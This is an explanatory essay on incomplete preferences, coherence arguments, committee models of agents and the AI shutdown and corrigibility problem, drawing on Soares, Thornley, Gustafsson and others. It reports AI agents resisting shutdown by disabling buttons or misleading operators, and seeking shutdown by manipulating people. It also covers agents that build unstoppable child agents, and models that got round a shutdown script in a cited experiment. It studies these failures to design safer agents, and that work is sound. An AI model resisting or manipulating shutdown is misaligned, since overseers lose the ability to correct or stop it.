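# Subagents, incomplete preferences and corrigibility

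## Preferences, subagents and the shutdown problem

Decision theory studies how agents, such as people, firms and computer programs, make choices. Its standard model of a rational agent is the expected-utility maximiser, which acts as though it had assigned a number (a utility) to every possible outcome and always chose the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. AI safety researchers have long worried that a powerful expected-utility maximiser would resist shutdown, because it could achieve more of almost any goal by staying on. One proposed remedy is to build agents with incomplete preferences, which do not fit this model. Such an agent has no preference between some options, even though it does not regard them as equally good. People disagree about whether a capable agent could keep its preferences incomplete, and about whether such an agent would let its operators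 turn it off.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, takes this relation as basic and defines the others from it in the standard way:

- The agent strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y and does not weakly prefer Y to X.
- The agent is indifferent between X and Y if it weakly prefers each to the other.
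- The agent has a preferential gap between X and Y if it weakly prefers neither to the other.

"Prefers" on its own means "strictly prefers". An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

A single choice will not tell an observer whether an agent is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences. In either case, an agent that has to choose might pick at random or keep what it already has. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give a practical example in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Companies train chatbots on the judgements of people who must say which of two answers is better, even if they cannot compare them. Such a person may choose the other answer when shown the same pair on another day, and a machine that assumes complete preferences will treat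 the reversal as irrational.

An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap, and the difference lies in how a small improvement to one option affects its preferences. Suppose an agent has no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. If a bill is added to one pot, the agent prefers that pot, and if a bill is removed instead, it prefers the other. The agent was therefore indifferent between the original pots. Now suppose the agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. It prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but it may still have no preference between the egg with a dollar and the album. If so, it has a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

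Philosophers use the same test on values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. Some philosophers reply that one career may well be better without our knowing it, or that "better" is vague, so it is indeterminate how the careers compare. These replies matter less for artificial agents, because a designer wants to know what the machine will choose. Thornley is willing to talk of an agent that merely acts as if it wanted things.

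The test rests on an assumption about the agent's other preferences. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. An example from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) shows why conditions are necessary. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. The drinker cares only about taste, and so is indifferent between cups that taste alike. Three lumps are therefore an improvement on one but are not preferred to two. This is the same pattern as with the egg and the album, but the drinker's preferences are complete and intransitive.

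### Representing an agent by a utility function

Transitivity is one of four conditions, or axioms, in a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The options in the theorem are lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one ticket. In words, the axioms are:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
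- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and some third lottery Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for it, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

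The continuity axiom implies that nothing is infinitely more important than anything else. An agent that put obeying a shutdown command above any amount of success at its task would violate the axiom. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building such agents.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u*, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

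EU(X) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

If this is true of an agent, the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility. This describes only the pattern of its preferences, so a program can be represented this way even if none of its code computes a utility. The scale of the utilities is arbitrary, because doubling every number or adding ten to each leaves the preferences unchanged.

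A single preferential gap makes the representation impossible. The agent has no preference between the egg and the album, so they must be assigned the same number. It also has no preference between the egg with a dollar and the album, so those must have the same number too. The egg and the egg with a dollar would then have the same number, although the agent prefers the egg with a dollar.

### Dominated strategies and money pumps

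The usual reason to expect an agent to satisfy the axioms is that violating them can leave it worse off by its own preferences. A dominated strategy is a course of action that leaves the agent with something it likes less than what another available course would have given it. A money pump is a sequence of choices, known in advance, in which an agent's preferences lead or allow it to follow a dominated strategy.

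Gustafsson opens with a professor whose preferences are circular. The professor has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000, but prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to that offer, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the original full professorship to the associate professorship. A dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the professor has the original contract back and is $60 poorer. As it stands, the story proves little, because a professor who knew what was coming would stop partway. An agent can lose to somebody better informed without having anything wrong with its preferences, so the definition requires that the agent know the whole sequence beforehand. Gustafsson then builds versions in which agents with circular preferences lose money even when they look ahead.

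Preferential gaps expose an agent to a weaker kind of money pump. Suppose an agent owns the egg and can either keep it or move on to a further choice, between the album and the egg less one dollar. It does not prefer the egg to the album, so it may move on. Nor does it prefer the album to the egg less a dollar, so it may then take the egg less a dollar. It has then lost a dollar for nothing. But it could have kept the egg, or taken the album, without acting against any of its preferences. A money pump is forcing if refusing would be irrational at every step. It is non-forcing if going along is never irrational but the agent could rationally refuse at some step. This pump appears to be non-forcing.

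Gustafsson thinks a careful agent would keep the egg at the outset, since moving on can bring it nothing it prefers to the egg and might cost it a dollar. He then uses this same caution to construct a forcing pump. Let the agent own the egg, let its gap between the egg and the album survive changes of a dollar or two, and let it know that it will face these choices in order:

1. Pay $1 and stop, keeping the egg, or refuse and go on.
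2. Pay $2 and stop, keeping the egg, or refuse and go on.
3. Swap the egg for the album and stop, or refuse and go on.
4. Swap the egg for the album less $1, or keep the egg.

The agent reasons backwards. At the final choice, it might choose either option. Refusing the straight swap for the album therefore risks ending with the album less a dollar and has no chance of leading to anything the agent prefers to the album, so a cautious agent would accept the swap. The offer to pay $2 is then in effect a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and the agent might choose either. Refusing to pay $1 at the beginning therefore risks losing $2, with no chance of an outcome the agent prefers to having paid the $1. So the agent pays the dollar, although it could have kept both the egg and the dollar by refusing every offer.

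The derivation is valid, but it needs the rule of caution as well as the agent's preferences. It also needs a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, under which what it is rational to choose now depends only on the options still available, not on what the agent turned down earlier. Much of the disagreement over incomplete preferences is about whether a capable machine would follow that principle.

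### Two senses of "subagent"

An agent's preferences are path-dependent when its preferences between the same visible options depend on how it reached its present state. For example, a traveller might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia.

We can describe an agent with path-dependent or incomplete preferences as a committee, where each member is a utility function with a veto over any change. Imagine a pizza buyer made up of two members, one that wants pepperoni and one that wants mushrooms. The buyer won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, because one member would veto the trade. It will trade either pizza for one with both toppings, because both members approve. The members are part of the description and need not exist as separate programs inside the machine.

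"Subagent" can also mean a separate agent that an agent builds, copies or launches, called a child agent. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a machine that has a shutdown button and builds new machines without one. Pressing the button would stop the original and leave its children running. An agent with a single utility function can build child agents, and an agent best described as a committee may never build any.

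### The shutdown problem and corrigibility

The shutdown problem, as Thornley states it, is the problem of designing an artificial agent that:

1. shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button;
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

An agent is shutdownable if it meets the first two conditions. Even a machine that does nothing meets them. Thornley includes competence because developers might choose a useful agent over a shutdownable one if they couldn't have both.

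The button stands for any command to stop. An agent with a goal has a reason to prevent the press, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell put as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The ban on causing the press addresses the opposite failure, in which the agent tries to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues considered an agent that earns one reward for working and another for shutting down once the button is pressed. If the reward for shutting down is too small, the agent will give up some reward to keep people away from the button. If it is too large, the agent will do the same to get the button pressed, and might deliberately cause harm to alarm its programmers into pressing it. The agent leaves the button alone only if it is indifferent, valuing the two prospects exactly equally, and as with the pots of dollar bills, the slightest improvement to either one ends that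 indifference. A preferential gap would survive such small improvements, which is the main reason that people working on shutdown became interested in incomplete preferences.

Corrigibility is broader than shutdownability. Soares and colleagues define a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures (or at least report them), and preserves their ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or creates new agents, which must also be corrigible. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than human values as a whole, because the mistakes of a system that stays open to correction need not be permanent. Soares and colleagues studied shutdown, a crude form of correction, as a small model of the larger problem. A shutdownable agent could still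 deceive its operators about other matters or leave a broken shutdown button unrepaired.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing shutdown from even the narrower conditions, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. He also doubts that experiments so far show much about catastrophic cases. In the one he examines most closely, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three leading models of 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the script between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour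 in three models by explaining more clearly how to comply. The models had a task to finish and little reason to think that stopping mattered, so the results are better evidence that pursuing a task can lead a model to disregard a shutdown command than that any of these systems has a settled preference for staying on.

The oldest position in the dispute over preferences is that a capable agent will avoid dominated strategies and therefore act as if it maximised one utility function. John Wentworth replied that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still avoid exploitation, and that such an agent is naturally described as a committee of utility maximisers. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) restates that view and then revises it, arguing that the committee's members would tend to strike bargains that turn it back into a single maximiser. Thornley holds that incomplete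 preferences can be stable without subagents. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) sets out his proposal to train agents to have preferences only between possible futures in which they run for the same length of time. Critics question whether such incomplete preferences would survive a long series of choices, and whether an agent that has them would pass them on to the agents it builds.

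## The view that a capable agent maximises one utility function

Many people in AI safety expect capable machines to end up with a single utility function, usually because of the coherence argument. According to this argument, an agent that does not act as though it maximised expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. A sufficiently capable agent would avoid this, so it will act as though it maximised expected utility. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales presents this as a surprisingly simple way to predict how future machines will behave, and credits Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky with inspiring it.

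### From avoiding losses to maximising utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from axioms. A machine whose design developed in some complicated way might not satisfy them, so Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, started from what an agent loses by violating them. He defined a vulnerability as anything that uses up an agent's resources (space, time, matter or energy) with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. For example, someone who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles and waste fuel.

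Omohundro expected self-improving systems to converge on expected-utility maximisation, whether they began as neural networks, theorem-provers or something else. He reasoned that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself could look for its own vulnerabilities before they did any harm, and would have a reason to fix them. Many animals survive with vulnerabilities that evolution has not removed. Omohundro once watched a bird attack its reflection in a car bumper for hours, and it came back every day for a month. Its ancestors had never encountered shiny bumpers, so natural selection had not removed the fault.

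He also argued that a chess program that maximises wins will try to protect itself, even if its programmer never thought of the possibility, because it can't win games once it has been switched off. Omohundro (2008) repeated the warning for a chess-playing robot, which would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a 2017 essay for the explanatory website Arbital, extends the argument about circular preferences to prices. In its example, Robert runs a hospital and wants only to save as many lives as possible with $100 million. He can buy a liver transplant, which costs $1 million and saves one life, or dialysis machines, which cost $100,000 and save three lives each. If he pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he saves 29 fewer people than he could have with the same money. Once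 he has removed all waste of this kind, an observer can describe him as trading dollars for lives at a consistent price, even if he has no price in mind. If he accepts everything below $500,000 a life, rejects everything above $600,000 and meets nothing in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his behaviour equally well.

The same reasoning applies to someone with several goals. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She swaps the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She finishes with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. If no set of relative values for fruit is consistent with someone's trades, some rearrangement of those trades would have left them with more fruit. Yudkowsky adds that no real agent can do the computation that perfect coherence requires. But a machine much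 cleverer than we are might look coherent to us because it makes only mistakes that we can't detect.

Alice's case requires only that she prefer more of each fruit to less, so she could have a preferential gap between apples and oranges and still trade without waste. An observer could then find prices that fit her trades, but different prices might have fitted if she had faced different offers. So avoiding waste in each situation does not show that one utility function covers every situation the agent might have met, all of which matter for shutdown.

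### The money pump for completeness

Omohundro's driver could see the loop coming and stay put. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson constructs cases where looking ahead does not help. Take the professor with circular preferences, who holds the contract for a full professorship, and suppose the dean announces three offers in advance:

1. Pay $20 to end the meeting and keep the contract.
2. If not, swap it for the associate professorship and stop.
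3. If not, swap it for the assistant professorship or keep it.

The professor would accept the last swap, so refusing the second offer leads to the assistant professorship. The professor prefers the associate professorship, and so would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to the associate professorship, which the professor likes less than the full professorship minus $20. So the professor accepts the first offer and pays $20 for a contract they could have had for free by refusing every offer.

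It is harder to pump money out of an agent with a preferential gap. The owner of the egg could keep it (call this A) or go on to a choice between the album (B) and the egg less a dollar (A−). Gustafsson calls this sequence the single-souring money pump. The owner's preferences permit it to lose the dollar this way but don't force it to. To get from a permitted loss to a failure of rationality, Gustafsson argues as follows:

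1. Knowingly paying for something you could have kept for free is irrational. Going on and then taking A− is therefore an irrational sequence of choices.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not at fault, then at least one of the choices is irrational. Otherwise there would be no moment at which the agent went wrong.
3. The second choice is not the irrational one. By then A is out of reach, and under decision-tree separability only the options still available matter.
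4. So the mistake was to go on. Whether a choice is rational now cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so going on is a mistake even for an agent that then takes B.

This is an argument for the rule of caution, and an agent that follows the rule keeps A and loses nothing. But in the longer sequence of four offers, the same rule leads the agent to pay a dollar at the start. The argument from that sequence also assumes that if a gap between two options survives a small loss to one, it survives a small loss to the other. Finally, Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force the agent to act irrationally in any possible situation. An agent with gaps is then irrational even if nobody ever makes it those offers.

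Step 3 is the easiest to resist. If the agent knows that it settles such ties by a fixed rule, and that the rule will pick B, going on looks harmless. Gustafsson replies that this gives the agent a reason at the second choice that is unrelated to the options available then, which separability forbids. This reply is only as strong as the case for separability, and a machine could follow a rule of never taking A− after passing up A whether or not philosophers consider that rational.

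Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while Omohundro is predicting what machines will become by repairing themselves. Gustafsson says, for example, that his argument against circular preferences does not aim to show that they are likely to have bad effects. Self-repair removes losses, but a machine can stop losing money by changing how it chooses, without filling the gaps in its preferences. Predicting that its preferences will become complete therefore requires a reason to think that filling the gaps is the easier or more likely repair.

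Completeness matters a lot because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other three axioms all assume it. Even with that assumption, he finds only something close to a money-pump argument for continuity.

### The theorems behind the argument

Supporters often present the coherence argument as a matter of mathematics. Yudkowsky refers to a "large family of coherence theorems", which, according to Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, show roughly that an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent preference ordering must be following dominated strategies. Thornley, who went through the results that people usually cite, objects that there are no coherence theorems, in the sense of theorems proving that any agent not representable as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy.

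| Result | What it establishes | Why it does not rule out preferential gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent is representable as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms | Completeness is one of the axioms, and dominated strategies don't come into it |
| Savage | A similar equivalence, which derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given | It also starts from axioms on preferences and does not mention dominated strategies |
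| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another representation theorem of the same kind | The same |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent is open to bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability, or if it revises them by any rule other than the standard one (conditionalisation) | They constrain beliefs and leave preferences alone |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions have the same structure as probabilities | It too is only about beliefs |
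| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the possible circumstances | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

The complete class theorem comes closest, since it connects dominated strategies with expected utility, but it doesn't apply to agents with preferential gaps. Thornley finds a related fault in the paper behind Omohundro's talk. Omohundro showed that a rational agent's preferences aren't circular and inferred that they put all options in a single order. This doesn't follow, because the preferences of the owner of the egg and the album aren't circular but still don't put all options in a single order.

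Several readers replied that Thornley was arguing about a word. In their view, a coherence theorem is any result of the form "if you avoid this kind of self-defeating behaviour, we can view you as having that kind of consistency", and many such results exist. One critic proved a small example. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for swapping any possible world for any other, and it never loses money overall on a round trip. Then if it would pay to move from a first world to a second, and from the second to a third, it would have to receive money to move from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted this as a theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. The critic had already said that the set-up assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every swap.

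The same critic thought that an English summary of a theorem need not list every assumption, and that others had already questioned this one. A defender of Yudkowsky's essay noted that it never mentions von Neumann and Morgenstern, so objections to their axioms don't apply to it. Another reader replied more substantively that completeness is reasonable to expect, because trading with one another over time pushes agents back towards something like expected utility. That may be right, but this claim about what happens to agents over time needs its own argument.

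Both sides agree on what the theorems assume, so the dispute over the name makes little difference to someone designing a machine. Thornley is right that the mathematics doesn't rule out a capable agent with preferential gaps, but this doesn't show that such agents are likely or that they would keep those gaps.

The conclusion of the coherence argument is also weaker than it sounds. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour fits some utility function, namely one that rates that history above all others. Even a machine that twitched at random would therefore count as maximising a utility function. To conclude that coherent machines would be dangerous, we also need a reason to expect them to pursue goals in the world. One reason is that developers are trying to build machines that do.

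### Why one utility function makes shutdown hard

Soares and colleagues model an agent with a single utility function. The agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent sees which and acts again. The programmers have two utility functions. One is for normal work and may contain mistakes, and the other rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to score the agent by the first if nobody presses the button and by the second if somebody does.

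Suppose that shutting down is worth 4 to the agent, continuing is worth 10, and the probability of a press is 0.5. Its expected utility is

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.

If the agent could prevent the button press, it would get 10 minus the utility it gave up to do so. It will therefore give up anything less than 3 to prevent the press, whether by disabling the button or by misleading the people who might press it. Lowering the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.4 is worth up to 0.6.

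If the values are reversed, so that shutting down is worth 10 and continuing is worth 4, the agent will give up any amount of utility under 3 to make sure that somebody presses the button. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, recommend building agents of roughly this kind. Such an agent would use any new power to switch itself off, so an escape from human control would end in shutdown instead of harm. They accept that it would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, but they think this is a less serious problem than Soares and colleagues do.

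If both outcomes are worth exactly 10, the agent has no reason to interfere in either direction, but it is hard to keep them equal. If good luck raises the value of continuing to 11, the agent will give up as much as 0.5 utility to prevent a press. If a setback lowers it to 9, the agent will give up as much as 0.5 to cause one. Soares and colleagues note that near-equality is enough when interfering uses up a lot of utility, so an agent that would lose at least 1 by any method would ignore these differences. But a more capable agent will probably find methods that lose less.

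Soares and colleagues object to the apparently simpler option of adding a penalty for interference, because the agent would still want to affect the button and would look for methods that the penalty's wording failed to cover. They think it unwise to run a search that would harm us if it succeeded, even if we expect it to fail. Making the agent uncertain about its goal does not clearly help either. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to be, might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

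### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to keep the two outcomes equal as circumstances change. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists what the method should achieve: the agent wants to keep its switch working, even if it can modify itself, and wants neither to prevent nor to cause the switch's use. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives a correction, *f*, whenever somebody presses the button:

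*f* = (expected utility of normal work if nobody presses) − (expected utility of shutting down if somebody presses)

With the original numbers, *f* is 10 − 4 = 6, so the agent expects 10 either way. If its prospects improve to 11, *f* rises to 7. The correction depends on the agent's first action but not on its second, so the agent can't gain by ignoring the button once somebody has pressed it. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when told to and won't give up any utility merely to change the probability of a press.

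They also found two serious defects. The first is that the agent won't give up any utility to remain able to shut down properly. For example, it might be writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. With software that obeys the button, normal work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4. Software that ignores the button is slightly quicker to write, so normal work is worth 11, but a shutdown that leaves the machines running is worth −96. The correction rises from 6 to 107, so the agent expects 11 whether or not anyone presses the button, and it chooses the software that ignores the button. A similar problem affects any child agents it builds.

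The second defect is that the agent plans as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility of normal work, given no press, is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely. On a larger scale, an agent like this might take wild gambles and commit itself to doing something destructive whenever they failed, so that people would shut it down.

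Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical button presses might fix the second defect. They expected the first to be harder to fix, because the method works by compensating the agent for whatever it loses through shutdown. Armstrong's own version avoids the first defect but still makes the agent act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles. Soares and colleagues concluded that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, but they did not know what would replace it.

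### Thornley's shutdown theorems

An agent can have a motive to interfere with its shutdown button without being a full expected-utility maximiser. Thornley proved three theorems that identify which assumptions produce this motive, so that a designer can see which ones to give up.

The first theorem is about an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where its choice affects only the probability of a press. The theorem has six conditions:

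- **Option set independence.** The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- **Backward induction.** The agent predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now.
- **Indifference to attempted button manipulation.** The agent does not care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button.
- **Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries.** Moving probability between prospects that the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
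- **Transitivity.** This is the axiom from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.
- **Better chances.** The agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers the prospect in which the button stays unpressed, and to cause the press if it prefers the prospect in which somebody presses the button.

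This result does not apply to an agent with no preference either way, but the second theorem shows that an agent can rarely lack a preference if its preferences satisfy option set independence, transitivity and completeness. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, then it prefers to Y anything it prefers to X, and likes less than Y anything it likes less than X. For example, suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It can have a short run or a long one, can discover between zero and five facts in either, and prefers more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most six, so it prefers one run to the other in at least 30.

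The third theorem shows that the time and energy needed to interfere with the button won't always deter an agent. If the agent meets five conditions, it will in some cases give up part of its goal early on to prevent or cause a later press. Three of the conditions are option set independence, transitivity and completeness. The fourth is that the agent is indifferent between futures with the same utility at every step and a button press at the same time. The fifth is patience, meaning that the agent will sometimes accept less now to get more later. For example, the fact-finder might prefer discovering no facts at the first step and 101 at the second to discovering 50 at the first and none at the second. If it is also indifferent between shutting down straight away and shutting down after one more step without discoveries, it will sacrifice the 50 facts to avoid being shut down before the second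 step. More patient agents will sacrifice more, and a very impatient agent would be of little use.

Each way out of the theorems involves giving up at least one condition, and some conditions are too valuable to give up. An agent that violated backward induction, for example, could not think even one step ahead. Training an agent to dislike interfering with its button removes the indifference to manipulation in the first theorem, but Thornley doubts that developers could rely on this. An agent that has learned not to block somebody's path to the button may not have learned to avoid building a decoy button or talking people out of pressing the real one. A dislike that was strong enough in training might also be outweighed when the agent meets a far bigger opportunity than any it has seen before. Making agents impatient weakens the third theorem's patience condition but also makes the agents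 less useful. Developers would also have to make sure that interfering always required the agent to give up more than it was willing to.

Armstrong's utility indifference violates option set independence because the correction changes with the options available. Goldstein and Robinson can keep every condition because they accept an agent that wants to be shut down.

Thornley proposes giving up completeness and explains why with a simpler version of the second theorem. Suppose an agent prefers a long run that earns $2 to an equally long run that earns $1, and a shorter run is also possible. An agent with complete preferences can lack a preference between the short run and at most one of the long runs, but an agent with preferential gaps can lack a preference between the short run and each long run while still preferring $2 to $1.

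## The view that agents with incomplete preferences are committees

A pair of utility functions fits the agent with preferential gaps between the short run and each of the long runs, though no single function does. Suppose one function favours long runs, the other favours short runs, and both favour money. If the agent makes only trades that lower neither function, it will give up $1 for $2 at the same length, but it won't trade a long run for the short one or the reverse. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) argued that a construction like this works for every agent whose preferences aren't cyclic. Each utility function is a member of the committee, which he calls a subagent.

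### From a graph to a committee

Wentworth draws an agent's preferences as a graph, with options as points joined by arrows. The agent prefers B to A exactly when a path of arrows leads from A to B. For the pizza buyer, arrows lead from plain cheese to pepperoni and to mushroom, and from each of those to a pizza with both toppings. No path connects pepperoni and mushroom in either direction. Wentworth takes a missing path to mean that the agent would rather keep what it has. This buyer therefore never swaps one of these two pizzas for the other, whereas an indifferent buyer would swap them back and forth as long as it cost nothing.

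He requires only that the graph contain no cycles, since an agent with cyclic preferences would pay to go around the cycle. Preferences drawn this way are also transitive, because two arrows in a row make a path.

A finite graph without cycles always has at least one point that no arrow enters. We can give that option the number 0 and delete it, then give 1 to an option that no remaining arrow enters, and so on. The pizzas might come out as cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both 3. Whenever the buyer prefers one pizza to another, the preferred pizza has the higher number. Wentworth calls such a numbering a weak utility function. But it also puts mushroom above pepperoni, so anyone who read it as an ordinary utility function would expect the buyer to give up a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one. Swapping the 1 and the 2 would give an equally good weak utility function and the opposite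 prediction.

Wentworth knew of no standard name for these functions, but mathematicians call them Richter–Peleg functions (Hack, Braun and Gottwald, 2022, *On a geometrical notion of dimension for partially ordered sets*). *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) uses the name "Aumann utility" for a version that applies to lotteries and also respects indifference. An agent that maximises such a function never picks an option when it prefers another one on offer, but an observer can't tell from the function which options the agent is undecided between.

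A committee preserves that information. Give the pizza buyer two members with these utilities:

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each member vetoes any change that would lower its utility and approves everything else, so the changes that all members approve match the paths in the graph exactly.

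The members also reproduce a preferential gap. Suppose a dollar is worth 0.1 to each of them. If the buyer has a mushroom pizza and is offered a pepperoni pizza plus a dollar, the trade would lower the mushroom member's utility from 1 to 0.1, so the buyer still refuses. That member would need $10 to approve the trade.

No approved trade lowers any member's utility, so no series of approved trades can either. A committee that owns the Fabergé egg will refuse to swap it for the album, and one that owns the album will refuse to swap it for the egg minus a dollar. A series of single trades therefore can't take a committee from the egg to the egg minus a dollar.

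The smallest committee that reproduces a graph has as many members as the graph's order dimension, which Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller introduced in 1941. The order dimension is the smallest number of complete rankings such that the agent prefers B to A exactly when every ranking puts B above A. For the pizzas, the order dimension is two. One ranking is cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both, and the other swaps pepperoni and mushroom.

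With a third topping, the committee needs a third member. Suppose the buyer likes pepperoni, mushrooms and olives, welcomes any extra topping, and never gives one up. Consider only pizzas with one or two toppings. The buyer won't trade a pepperoni pizza for one with mushrooms and olives, so some member must rank pepperoni above that pair. Likewise, some member must rank mushroom above pepperoni and olives, and some member must rank olives above pepperoni and mushrooms. If there were only two members, one of them would have to hold two of these rankings. Say it holds the first two. Because the buyer welcomes extra toppings, this member must also rank each two-topping pizza at least as high as either of its toppings alone. So it ranks pepperoni above mushrooms and olives, which it ranks at least as high as mushroom, which it ranks above pepperoni and olives, which it ranks at least as high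 as pepperoni. It would then rank pepperoni above itself, which is impossible. Three members, one for each topping, are enough.

Hack and colleagues note that for a countable set of options, the smallest number of utility functions that reproduces the ordering equals the order dimension. The two numbers can differ when there are uncountably many options. Suppose an agent ranks its prospects by the probability of obeying a shutdown command and uses expected success at its task only to break ties, which is the kind of priority ordering that Benavoli and colleagues favour. The ranking is complete, so its order dimension is one, but no single utility function or countable set of them represents it. The committee view therefore doesn't cover one of the designs that people have proposed for shutdown.

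### Preferences that depend on the past

The traveller whose preference between New York and Boston depends on the previous stop seems to have a cycle. Wentworth removes it by splitting each city into two states, according to where the traveller came from. One arrow then leads from Boston to New York among the Washington states, and another leads from New York to Boston among the Philadelphia states. No arrow crosses between the two halves, because the traveller can't change where they came from. Two members are enough to reproduce this graph:

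| Full state | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, from Washington | 0 | 2 |
| New York, from Washington | 1 | 3 |
| New York, from Philadelphia | 2 | 0 |
| Boston, from Philadelphia | 3 | 1 |

Both members approve of going to New York in the first half and Boston in the second, and one of them would veto any change from one half to the other.

Wentworth calls the extra information hidden state, and his main real example of it is the distribution of wealth in a financial market. Suppose Carol always spends three quarters of her money on apples and the rest on oranges, while Dan does the reverse, and they have $100 between them. In one history Carol has $80 of it, apples cost $1.10 and oranges cost $0.90. Together they buy about 59 apples and 39 oranges. In another history Dan has the $80 and the prices are swapped, so they buy about 39 apples and 59 oranges. In each history,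 the other history's basket would have cost them about $96. A single buyer who always wanted more fruit would not make both choices, because each would show a preference for the chosen basket over the other.

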